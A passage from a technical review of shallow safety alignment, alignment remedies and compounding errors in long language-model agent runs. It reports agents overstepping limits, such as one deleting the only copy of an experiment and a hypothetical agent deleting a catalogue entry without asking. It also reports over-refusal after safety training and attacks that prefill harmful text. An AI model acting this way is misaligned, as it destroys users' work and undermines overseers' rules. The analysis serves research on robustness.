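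*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) generalizes this. Before computing probabilities, a model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. How much a small change in these scores in a given context affects the overall share of aligned responses depends partly on how likely the model is to reach that context. It also depends on $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability that the response will turn out aligned from that point. This factor is 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5, but only about 0.01 after "Sorry" has raised $a$ to 0.99.

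The paper connects shallow alignment with the probability of reaching a context, since any particular long opening is improbable. But there are far more long openings than short ones, and at any length that every response reaches, their probabilities add up to 1. A lesson that carries over to many late contexts is therefore not weakened by the low probability of each one. The factor $a(1-a)$ explains more, because a few words often settle whether a response will be a refusal.

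Neither account explains why the opening should change most when training covers every token of a refusal, as supervised fine-tuning does. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in line with the text so far. (Self-conditioning on errors is a related tendency.) The paper assumes that once a refusal is under way, the base model can predict each next token with near certainty. Formally, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a position after which the base model gives the actual next token of the response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$.

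The next premise is that confident predictions yield small gradients. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_j$ the probability of token $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i}=p_j(\mathbb{1}[i=j]-p_i).$$

When one token has nearly all the probability, these derivatives are all close to zero. Lyu and colleagues prove that their squares add up to less than $2\varepsilon$. A training step that changes the scores therefore hardly changes the probabilities.

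The rest follows by repetition. The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and of direct preference optimisation (DPO) are sums over tokens, and each late token contributes at most

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. So the first training step changes mainly the opening. The late predictions stay confident, the same reasoning applies to the next step, and training ends with a model that differs from its base mainly in the first few tokens.

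### Testing the premise

Lyu and colleagues measured the confidence of two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by recording the probability they assigned to each actual next token in a response. The responses were a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful requests. For both, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5.

The proof requires values close to 1. The paper acknowledges this and presents the measurement as support for a weaker version of the premise. It also argues that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. That is a fair description of language, but it doesn't fix the proof, which at $\varepsilon=0.5$ limits the squared derivatives to 1, the same limit it gives for any distribution, however uncertain.

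Tokens with a probability of 0.5 also produce sizeable gradients. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of one token's loss with respect to the scores has a length between $1-p$ and about $1.41(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. At $p=0.5$, that is roughly half the length for a completely unexpected token. One Llama refusal quoted by Qi and colleagues is 325 tokens long, so 320 tokens follow the first five. Even with gradients half as large, those 320 could easily outweigh the opening. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the paper's limit on their combined contribution is still about 46*C*, while a single token can contribute at most 1.41*C*.

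The argument looks more promising if it is revised to use the average gradient across training examples. Suppose the training data continue "I cannot" with "fulfill" half the time and "help" half the time, and the base model already gives each a probability of 0.5. Each example produces a sizeable gradient, but the "fulfill" and "help" gradients point in opposite directions and cancel. In general, the average gradient on the scores in a given context is the model's probabilities minus the frequencies in the data. It is therefore small if the base model continues refusals with about the right frequencies, even when the model is uncertain which token comes next. The results with supplied openings make it believable that the base model does this. Lyu and colleagues neither prove nor test this version.

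Another limitation is that their theorem caps the learning rate so that the weights can move only a fixed total distance, however many steps training takes. It assumes without proof that this distance is enough to align the opening.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, had earlier located the problem in position itself. In their account, early tokens get a strong training signal because they are part of the context for everything after them. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which weakens the signal, so training never finishes its work there. (In a transformer, the design behind these models, the signal from token 500 passes back through the same number of layers as the signal from token 5, so it isn't obvious why it should be weaker.)

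As evidence, they counted "base-favoured tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 of these at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens.

This is weak evidence of unfinished learning. Any two different distributions have base-favoured tokens, since the probabilities in each add up to 1. In the running example, "Sure" is base-favoured because training cut its probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The count also comes from comparing a base Llama 3.1 with an aligned Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.

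A base model would assign a low probability to a refusal that begins late, after some harmful text. Lyu and colleagues' account therefore predicts a strong training signal there, whereas an explanation based on position predicts a weak one. The results below show that models learn readily from such examples. This favours autoregressive consistency, though the signal could still weaken somewhat with position.

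### Sparse changes under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems produces a different pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on problems with checkable answers. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, which is more tightly constrained. The paper compares the models on fixed texts, which were the trained models' own solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

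The team measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. Its maximum is 0.69 nats, so its values aren't comparable with the KL figures above. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. DAPO uses no KL penalty, so such sparsity doesn't require one. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, throughout the response.

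Averaged over many solutions, the divergence was highest at the start, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Single solutions followed this pattern much less closely, with large changes scattered throughout. The large changes weren't tied to particular words either. "The" was among the most common tokens at heavily changed positions, yet at most of its occurrences the two models' predictions agreed. Even where the models differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL.

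To test whether these few positions matter, the team generated text with one model and substituted the other model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set threshold.

| Model writing | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
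| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model everything SimpleRL had added, or to take it away. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable, so a person reading the solution might not notice where it went wrong. However, the procedure has to run both models at every step to find which tokens to replace, so it isn't a way to improve a base model with 38 edits alone.

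Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps. The gains from reasoning training are therefore spread over many tokens, whereas a refusal depends mostly on its opening phrase. If training changes 5% of tokens however long a solution gets, a 10,000-token solution contains 500 changed tokens, and the sequence KL keeps growing with length. The experiments don't establish that the share stays constant, but they give no evidence that the changes stop after the opening.

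### Carrying the effect further into a response

As a direct remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training on responses that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. Lyu and colleagues compared this with their own extension, in which the harmful text can appear anywhere in a refusal. For each training example, they tried 32 positions and used the one from which the current model was least likely to recover. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B, after each kind of training, failed to return to a refusal.

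| Further training | Harmful text at the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Partway through a refusal, 25 tokens | Partway through, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Ordinary refusal training gave almost no protection in either place. Recovery training helped a great deal, but it helped most when the test resembled the training, and less as the harmful text grew beyond the 50 tokens used in training. The scoring is rough because it counts a continuation as a failure if its first 50 tokens contain no standard refusal phrase, even if the model only changed the subject. The paper doesn't report how often the retrained models refuse harmless requests.

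The protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma-2-9B model trained by the method of Qi and colleagues. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused in at most 1.3%. The protection was also fragile, as 50 steps of harmless instruction training lowered the Qi-trained model's refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

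*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) changes the order in which the model sees the responses, but not the responses themselves. It applies DPO to pairs of safe and unsafe responses. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. The method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs from easy to hard and splits them into three stages. Within each stage it gradually adds harder pairs, and after each stage the current model becomes the new reference model.

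The experiments compared Staged-Competence with ordinary DPO on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose original safety training had been removed. To measure how far into a response the effect reached, they took 200 unsafe responses and computed how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token. At positions 20 to 100, ordinary DPO lowered it by 3.3 nats on average, and Staged-Competence by 9.0. These averages correspond to dividing a token's probability by about 27 and about 8,100. On three outside benchmarks, the rate of harmful responses fell from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9% with Staged-Competence, and the success rate of five kinds of attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero, and scores on two general tests changed by about three points at most.

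Part of the gain could come from moving the reference, which lets a model end up further from its starting point. But the ordering evidently matters too, because an earlier method that also moves the reference but shuffles the pairs within each stage only reduced the harmful rate to about 19%.

In reasoning models, it is less clear which tokens count as the opening, because the answer may begin after thousands of tokens of reasoning. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, gave a safe answer 94.6% of the time, but its reasoning passed the safety test only 38.0% of the time. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning that rewards both the reasoning and the answer. Another model scores whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the whole output is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the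 answer offers something useful. Training raised DeepSeek-R1's reasoning score to 73.0% and its answer score to 98.8%. It also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score from 24.6% to 77.9%.

Safety training also made the smaller model refuse more harmless requests. On three tests designed to provoke such mistakes, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate only to 22.3%. The model's average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests barely changed (65.5% before training and 64.8% after).

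### More KL or better behaviour

KL measures only the size of a change, both at a single choice and late in a response. A model that wrote gibberish after its twentieth token would have a very high KL at every later position and would give no harmful instructions, but it would be useless.

An experiment by Bach and colleagues illustrates the problem. They ran an aligned Llama 3.1 alongside its base version and, at each step, penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the strength of that preference. Applied to the "Sorry" or "Sure" example with a penalty weight of 1, this would cut the probability of "Sure" from 10% to about 2% and raise the KL from 0.37 to 0.59 nats. The KL rises by construction, because the procedure amplifies whatever change training made. If training had made "Sure" more likely, the procedure would have made it more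 likely still, and the KL would have risen by exactly as much.

In the experiment, KL in harmful contexts fell from about 1.8 nats at early positions to 0.5 at later ones without the penalty, and from 10.0 to 6.0 with it. The success rate of attempts to bypass refusal dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, which is evidence of better behaviour in that test. Scores on most of the nine other benchmarks changed by less than two points, though the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. None of the nine benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the extra KL was useful.

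Kumar and colleagues' measurements of suppression have a similar gap, because they show that unsafe tokens lost probability but not which tokens gained it. DPO also trains directly against unsafe responses, and the 200 test responses came from the same dataset, so some suppression at every position was expected. Their results on outside benchmarks are better evidence, especially together with the near-zero refusal rate on harmless requests.

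Developers can also improve a model's behaviour late in a response without changing its weights. Any-Depth Alignment, a method from Zhang and colleagues, takes the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserts it again at regular intervals while the model is writing. It uses this marker because ordinary safety training teaches a model to decide there whether to refuse. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens on a separate branch, and the response stops if they contain a refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the branch and the original text continues. In the other version, a simple classifier determines whether to stop from the model's internal state at the marker.

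With Gemma-2-9B and 500 tokens of harmful text, the separate branch produced a refusal in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The classifier detected at least 99.7% of cases, and its detection rate stayed close to 100% up to 2,500 tokens. On harmless requests that contain alarming words, the branch wrongly intervened 6.2% of the time and the classifier 0.4%.

Between these checks, the model's next-token probabilities are unchanged, and so is its KL profile on any fixed text. The model's internal state therefore contained information about the harm even late in a harmful answer, where KL was low, but ordinary generation made little use of it. The method can let some harmful text out before the next check, its classifier needs access to the model's internals, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checks off.

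## When errors compound and when models recover

A model that has begun a refusal or a harmful answer tends to continue it. Mistakes can persist in the same way. According to a well-known argument, they make any model that writes one token at a time unreliable over long outputs.

### The argument for exponential failure

Yann LeCun (2024), a pioneer of neural networks, gave the argument on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *T* tokens is then correct with probability

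$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^T.$$

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.7% at 500. LeCun concluded that models that generate text one token at a time "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and that only a major redesign would fix this. The exposure effect follows the same arithmetic, and researchers have also fitted this curve, expressed as a half-life, to agents' success on tasks of different lengths.

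The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors at different steps are independent, and that errors are never repaired. The version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the words "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions describe the systems people run, particularly those that check their own work.

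Whether the no-repair premise holds depends on which errors *e* counts. A model might write "17 × 6 = 112" and correct it to 102 in the next line. If *e* includes slips like this, the premise is false. If *e* includes only errors that the model never corrects, the premise is true by definition, but then we can't infer *e* from the rate of visible slips, and *e* could be far below 1%.

If errors are independent but their rate varies, with rate $e_t$ at step *t*, the probability of success is roughly $\exp(-\sum_t e_t)$ when the rates are small, so it depends only on their sum. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, where the model makes a real decision, and that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and 980 others with a 0.001% error rate. It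 would be correct 81% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

Spreading the same total risk evenly over the 1,000 tokens would also give 81%, so unevenness alone does not produce that gain. The argument works only if key tokens become rarer as outputs get longer. That is plausible for an essay, but not for bookkeeping, where every new entry is another chance to get the total wrong.

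Errors that cluster can make clean runs more common. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total. If the errors fall independently, about 37 runs have none, but if ten bad runs contain all the errors, 90 have none. Dependence does harm when one error spoils later steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models this by making an error's effect on each later position proportional to how strongly that position depends on the position of the error. The paper contrasts code, where it assumes dependence is mostly local, with poetry, where one early error can damage the whole. The contrast is a bit too neat, since a wrong function definition can break code thousands of lines away, but in both cases an error does more damage when later text depends on it more strongly.

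**No repair.** Suppose an agent on track goes wrong with probability *e* at each step, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r*. In a long run, the share of time it spends off track settles at

$$\frac{e}{e+r}.$$

If the agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step (*e*) and a 10% chance of recovering once it has (*r*), it is on track at step 500 about 91% of the time, compared with 0.7% if it can't recover. Even with *r* at 1%, it is on track half the time.

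Models can't always be relied on to recover from their errors, though. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, with a stronger model judging each step. Errors occurred in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other, and the agent had limited ability to recover unaided. When nearly every run contains an error, success depends mostly on whether the agent recovers, so *ReflectPO* trains agents on examples of recovery.

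### What an error costs over a long run

Imitation learning theory explains more precisely what difference repair makes. An imitation learner learns to copy an expert's decisions, as a language model does when it trains on human text. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the learner's actions affect which situations it meets next. After one mistake, it may face a situation the expert never encountered and have no example to follow.

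Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation of the cost. Let the learner err with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while on track, and let each step off track cost 1. The first error comes at step *t* with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner is then lost for good, it pays for that step and all the remaining ones, which makes the expected cost

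$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\min\{T,\;\varepsilon T^2\}.$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make the first error, and the other from the number of steps it can spoil. A learner that returns to the right path at once pays only for the error itself, so its expected cost is $\varepsilon T$. Here are the expected costs for an error rate of 0.1%:

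| Steps | Lost for good | Ten steps to recover | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | about 1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | about 2 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | about 4 | 0.4 |

Doubling a trajectory's length nearly quadruples the total error if the learner can't recover from mistakes, but only doubles it if the learner can recover, even slowly.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that for every learning method, there is some task with quadratic growth. In their worst case, the learner faces situations it never saw in training, where it knows neither what the expert would do nor where its own actions would lead. Quadratic growth can still occur if the learner is allowed to ask the expert questions during its own runs. Telling the learner exactly how the environment responds to each action lowers the growth to at most $T^{1.5}$.

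### When length drops out

Under stronger assumptions, the chance that a model ever goes wrong need not grow with length. This is because next-token prediction is usually trained with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the actual next token. The log losses for all the tokens in an output add up to the negative log-probability of the whole output, so a model trained on single tokens is also learning to fit complete sequences.

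Take an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and *N* candidate learners, one of which copies the expert perfectly. Training picks a candidate with the lowest log loss on *n* complete demonstrations. The perfect copy has a loss of zero, so the winner must have a loss of zero too. Now consider a candidate with a chance $\eta$ of departing from the expert at some point in a run. The probability that it has zero loss on all *n* demonstrations is at most $(1-\eta)^n$. Allowing for all *N* candidates, the winner satisfies, with 95% confidence,

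$$\eta\le\frac{\ln(20N)}{n}.$$

For a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the limit is 1.7%, whether a run has ten steps or 10,000. If the whole run earns a reward between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most 0.017. If every step can earn up to 1, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, because the total possible reward does too.

The result holds only under demanding conditions: one candidate must match the expert, the demonstrations must be as long as the runs, and the number of candidates must not increase with length. The last condition holds when one rule covers every step. If each step needs its own rule, $\ln N$ grows in proportion to *T*, and with a reward at every step the shortfall from the expert's reward again grows quadratically. The result is therefore consistent with the lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues, whose worst case allows the right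 action to differ from step to step. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, as a human writer does, the guarantee is weaker and generally improves with the square root of *n*.

No language model matches human writers exactly, so this doesn't guarantee anything about real systems. But it shows that next-token training alone is not enough to make errors compound.

### Two early tests on generated text

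Text generation researchers called the same problem exposure bias. In training, a model predicts each word from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text. Many expected quality to get steadily worse as a result.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found little sign that errors compound. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages of 20 to 60 words, taken either from real text or from its own output. Real text improved automatic quality scores by about 1% at most, and the gap did not widen as the passages got longer. Human raters found a similar gap in quality and a gap of about 3% in how well the continuation fitted its context. The model could also recover from much worse text, which the researchers called self-recovery. When they shuffled the words in the passage,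 the model's next few words were noticeably worse, but the effect faded as it continued writing.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion using GPT-2 outputs of up to 512 tokens. The study compared GPT-2's next-token probabilities with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for an ideal model. Accumulated error grew faster than linearly with length, at a rate the paper described as nearly quadratic. With ordinary sampling, GPT-2 accumulated 39% more error than expected from its performance on real text. The excess was 61% with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

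The difference in length probably explains part of the disagreement, because a slow build-up of errors that is obvious at 512 tokens could be invisible at 60. Decoding also matters. He et al. mainly used ordinary sampling, while greedy decoding made GPT-2 repeat itself, in one case producing the same sentence about a naval blockade again and again. A model can recover from shuffled text because the text contains no pattern to continue, but a repeated sentence makes another repetition more likely.

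The two papers also measured different things. He et al. scored short stretches of text, mostly by their overlap with real writing. Arora et al. used log-probabilities, so a single token could add a large error. Their reference model may also have given text a worse score simply because it drifted from Wikipedia's style. Although error grew faster than linearly, the totals were modest. The worst-case bound allowed 512 times the error expected without compounding, but the measured figure was about 1.2 to 1.7 times, depending on the decoding method.

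### Mistakes in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a model's own mistakes from the effect of a long context, which neither earlier experiment did. Their task requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

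The first test used seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning beforehand. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The per-turn error rate also rose as the task went on, which conflicts with the premise that it stays constant.

To find out why, the researchers edited the model's history so that a chosen fraction of its 99 earlier answers were wrong, then scored only its update at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of the longer context. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. Since the researchers set the error rate themselves, an unlucky run of hard additions can't explain this further drop, so it is direct evidence of self-conditioning.

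Larger models were less affected by length. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at predicting what usually comes next in their context, which after many wrong answers is another wrong answer.

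Reasoning before each answer kept Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible explanation is that the software removed earlier reasoning from the context, so the models approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

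Other remedies were less reliable. Asking models to recheck their totals helped some at first, but it filled the context sooner and gave them more arithmetic to get wrong. Showing them only the most recent turns worked well, though mainly because a running sum requires only the last total. An agent that has to remember an instruction from turn 1 could not safely use this method.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Given a long list of words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six without reasoning. GPT-5, with reasoning, handled 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%. If the errors were independent and permanent, that would imply a rate of about one in 10,000 per word. (These were models from 2025.)

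How well this carries over to other work is less certain. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a simpler task, adding 1 to a written counter at every step. Counting stayed reliable at lengths where the running sum had failed, so the number of turns alone doesn't determine when a model fails. But *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that mistakes in the context reduced the performance of strong models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In those settings the mistake might come from the user, so the result isn't limited to self-conditioning.

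In conversation, a model's earlier replies can help or hurt. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a user revealed mathematics problems piece by piece, and deleting the model's past replies recovered part of the accuracy that models normally lose in this format. Premature answers had often confused the models that gave them. But when *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) neutralised past replies across 2,973 matched pairs of conversations, the average effect was only 0.027, though larger effects in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out.

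*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model keeps to a past time period set in an earlier turn. Accuracy fell quickly as conversations grew longer when the model relied on its own earlier replies, but not when the researchers supplied corrected ones. Removing the replies also failed, because the model then no longer kept to the period. For tasks like this, correcting the history works better than deleting it.

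### The first mistake in real agent runs

Sinha and colleagues could check every step against a known total. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic work and used human annotators to find mistakes. Their 2,518 agent runs covered software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis. Runs averaged 10 to 33 steps, depending on the field, and the longest had about 200. Annotators marked a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and also led away from a solution.

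After their first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake only about one time in seven. Similarly, Chen and colleagues report that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning.

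Errors also came in clusters:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

This rules out independence, but it doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because harder tasks have more wrong steps throughout. The running-sum experiment avoids this problem by injecting errors.

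After a wrong step, the next step was correct about 60% of the time in software engineering and 42% in computer use. So agents often resumed taking sensible steps, but from a bad starting point, such as a corrupted file or a false assumption. In 84.1% of failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct. The repair rate *r* in the simple model therefore has to measure how often the task gets back on track, not how often the next step looks reasonable.

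The difference between the fields comes largely from feedback. Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes, but failing tests exposed many of them and passing tests confirmed the fixes. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. Computer-use runs made up nearly three-quarters of the sample, so the overall figure of 69.5% reflects that mix and is not a general rate for agents.

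Rahman and colleagues conclude that long runs fail mainly because agents don't catch and reverse one early mistake. Their data support this for many runs, but about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and failed through several weak decisions that built up. First mistakes also occurred at widely varying points in a run, so "early" means before the later errors, not necessarily near the start.

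General-purpose models had trouble locating the first mistake. The best of six identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best figures to about half. Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, to judge every step of a run, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the large models did.

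They used it to choose among several complete attempts at the same task. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 test of computer use, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro made the choice. The gains were smaller in software engineering (75.6% to 78.0%) and biology (50.1% to 53.2%). This is best-of-*n* sampling applied to whole trajectories, so it doesn't make the agent itself better at recovering. The study doesn't test interrupting an agent as soon as it goes wrong, which would be a more ambitious use.

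### Mistakes and broken rules

LeCun's slide applied one formula to both factual accuracy and toxicity. The formula assumes that errors can't be repaired, and for alignment failures, whether that holds depends on what the developer requires. Suppose the museum's agent deletes the entry for the bronze lamp without asking, then restores it from a backup at the next step. The agent has met a requirement that the final catalogue be correct, but it has still broken the rule to ask first and can't undo that. For rules of this kind, the chance that the agent never breaks them falls with every risky opportunity, however good it is at recovering.

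Repair can still limit the damage if the action is reversible. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, and 75% of them were irreversible. In one example, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the run still counted as solved. Choosing a better run afterwards would not undo the loss unless each attempt took place in its own disposable copy of the environment.

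A constant rate is also a poor description of rule-breaking, because an agent will be more likely to break a rule at some points than at others, for instance when following the rule prevents it from finishing its task.

Violations are probably not independent either, since each one stays in the context as a precedent. The closest evidence so far comes from tests in which aligned models continued harmful text that someone else had placed in their answer. Repeated reward hacking by an agent would be a more natural case. The results on running sums can't be assumed to apply here, because a model might recognise a broken rule more easily than an arithmetic slip, or might treat the first violation as permission for the next. Reasoning before each answer could make either response more likely.

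The lack of feedback is likely to be a bigger obstacle. A software agent can learn from a failing test that its code is wrong, but the museum's catalogue accepts an unauthorised deletion without returning an error, and the deletion may even bring the task closer to completion. If agents recover mainly when the environment reports a problem, they will tend to miss violations that cause no technical fault. The museum could set the catalogue to reject any deletion that lacks the registrar's approval. The agent would then get an error message when it tried to break the rule, before the lamp's entry was deleted.

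## What success on longer tasks shows about the risk at each step

An agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths should give some sign of whether its risk of failure changes during a long run. The best-known data of this kind come from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used these data to argue first that this risk stays constant, then that it falls as a run goes on, and later that it might rise.

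### What a time horizon measures

METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task about six times. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is one half. The prediction comes from a curve that METR fits to all the results,

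$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

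A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent worked. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. Any hazard estimated from these data is therefore a risk per hour of human work, not per step or per token. METR also scores the finished work, so a mistake the agent repaired doesn't count as a failure. A broken rule doesn't count either, unless reviewers flag the run for reward hacking.

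### A constant hazard, then a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Success then follows the same curve as in LeCun's argument, with the 50% horizon $h$ as a half-life:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon ($\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5\approx 0.32$), because an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work gives a 51% chance of completing all three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord judged close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

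Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering. A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate at that length was still above 20%.

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, let the hazard change by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis:

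$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines whether the hazard falls over time ($k<1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k>1$). Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. At $k=0.6$, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

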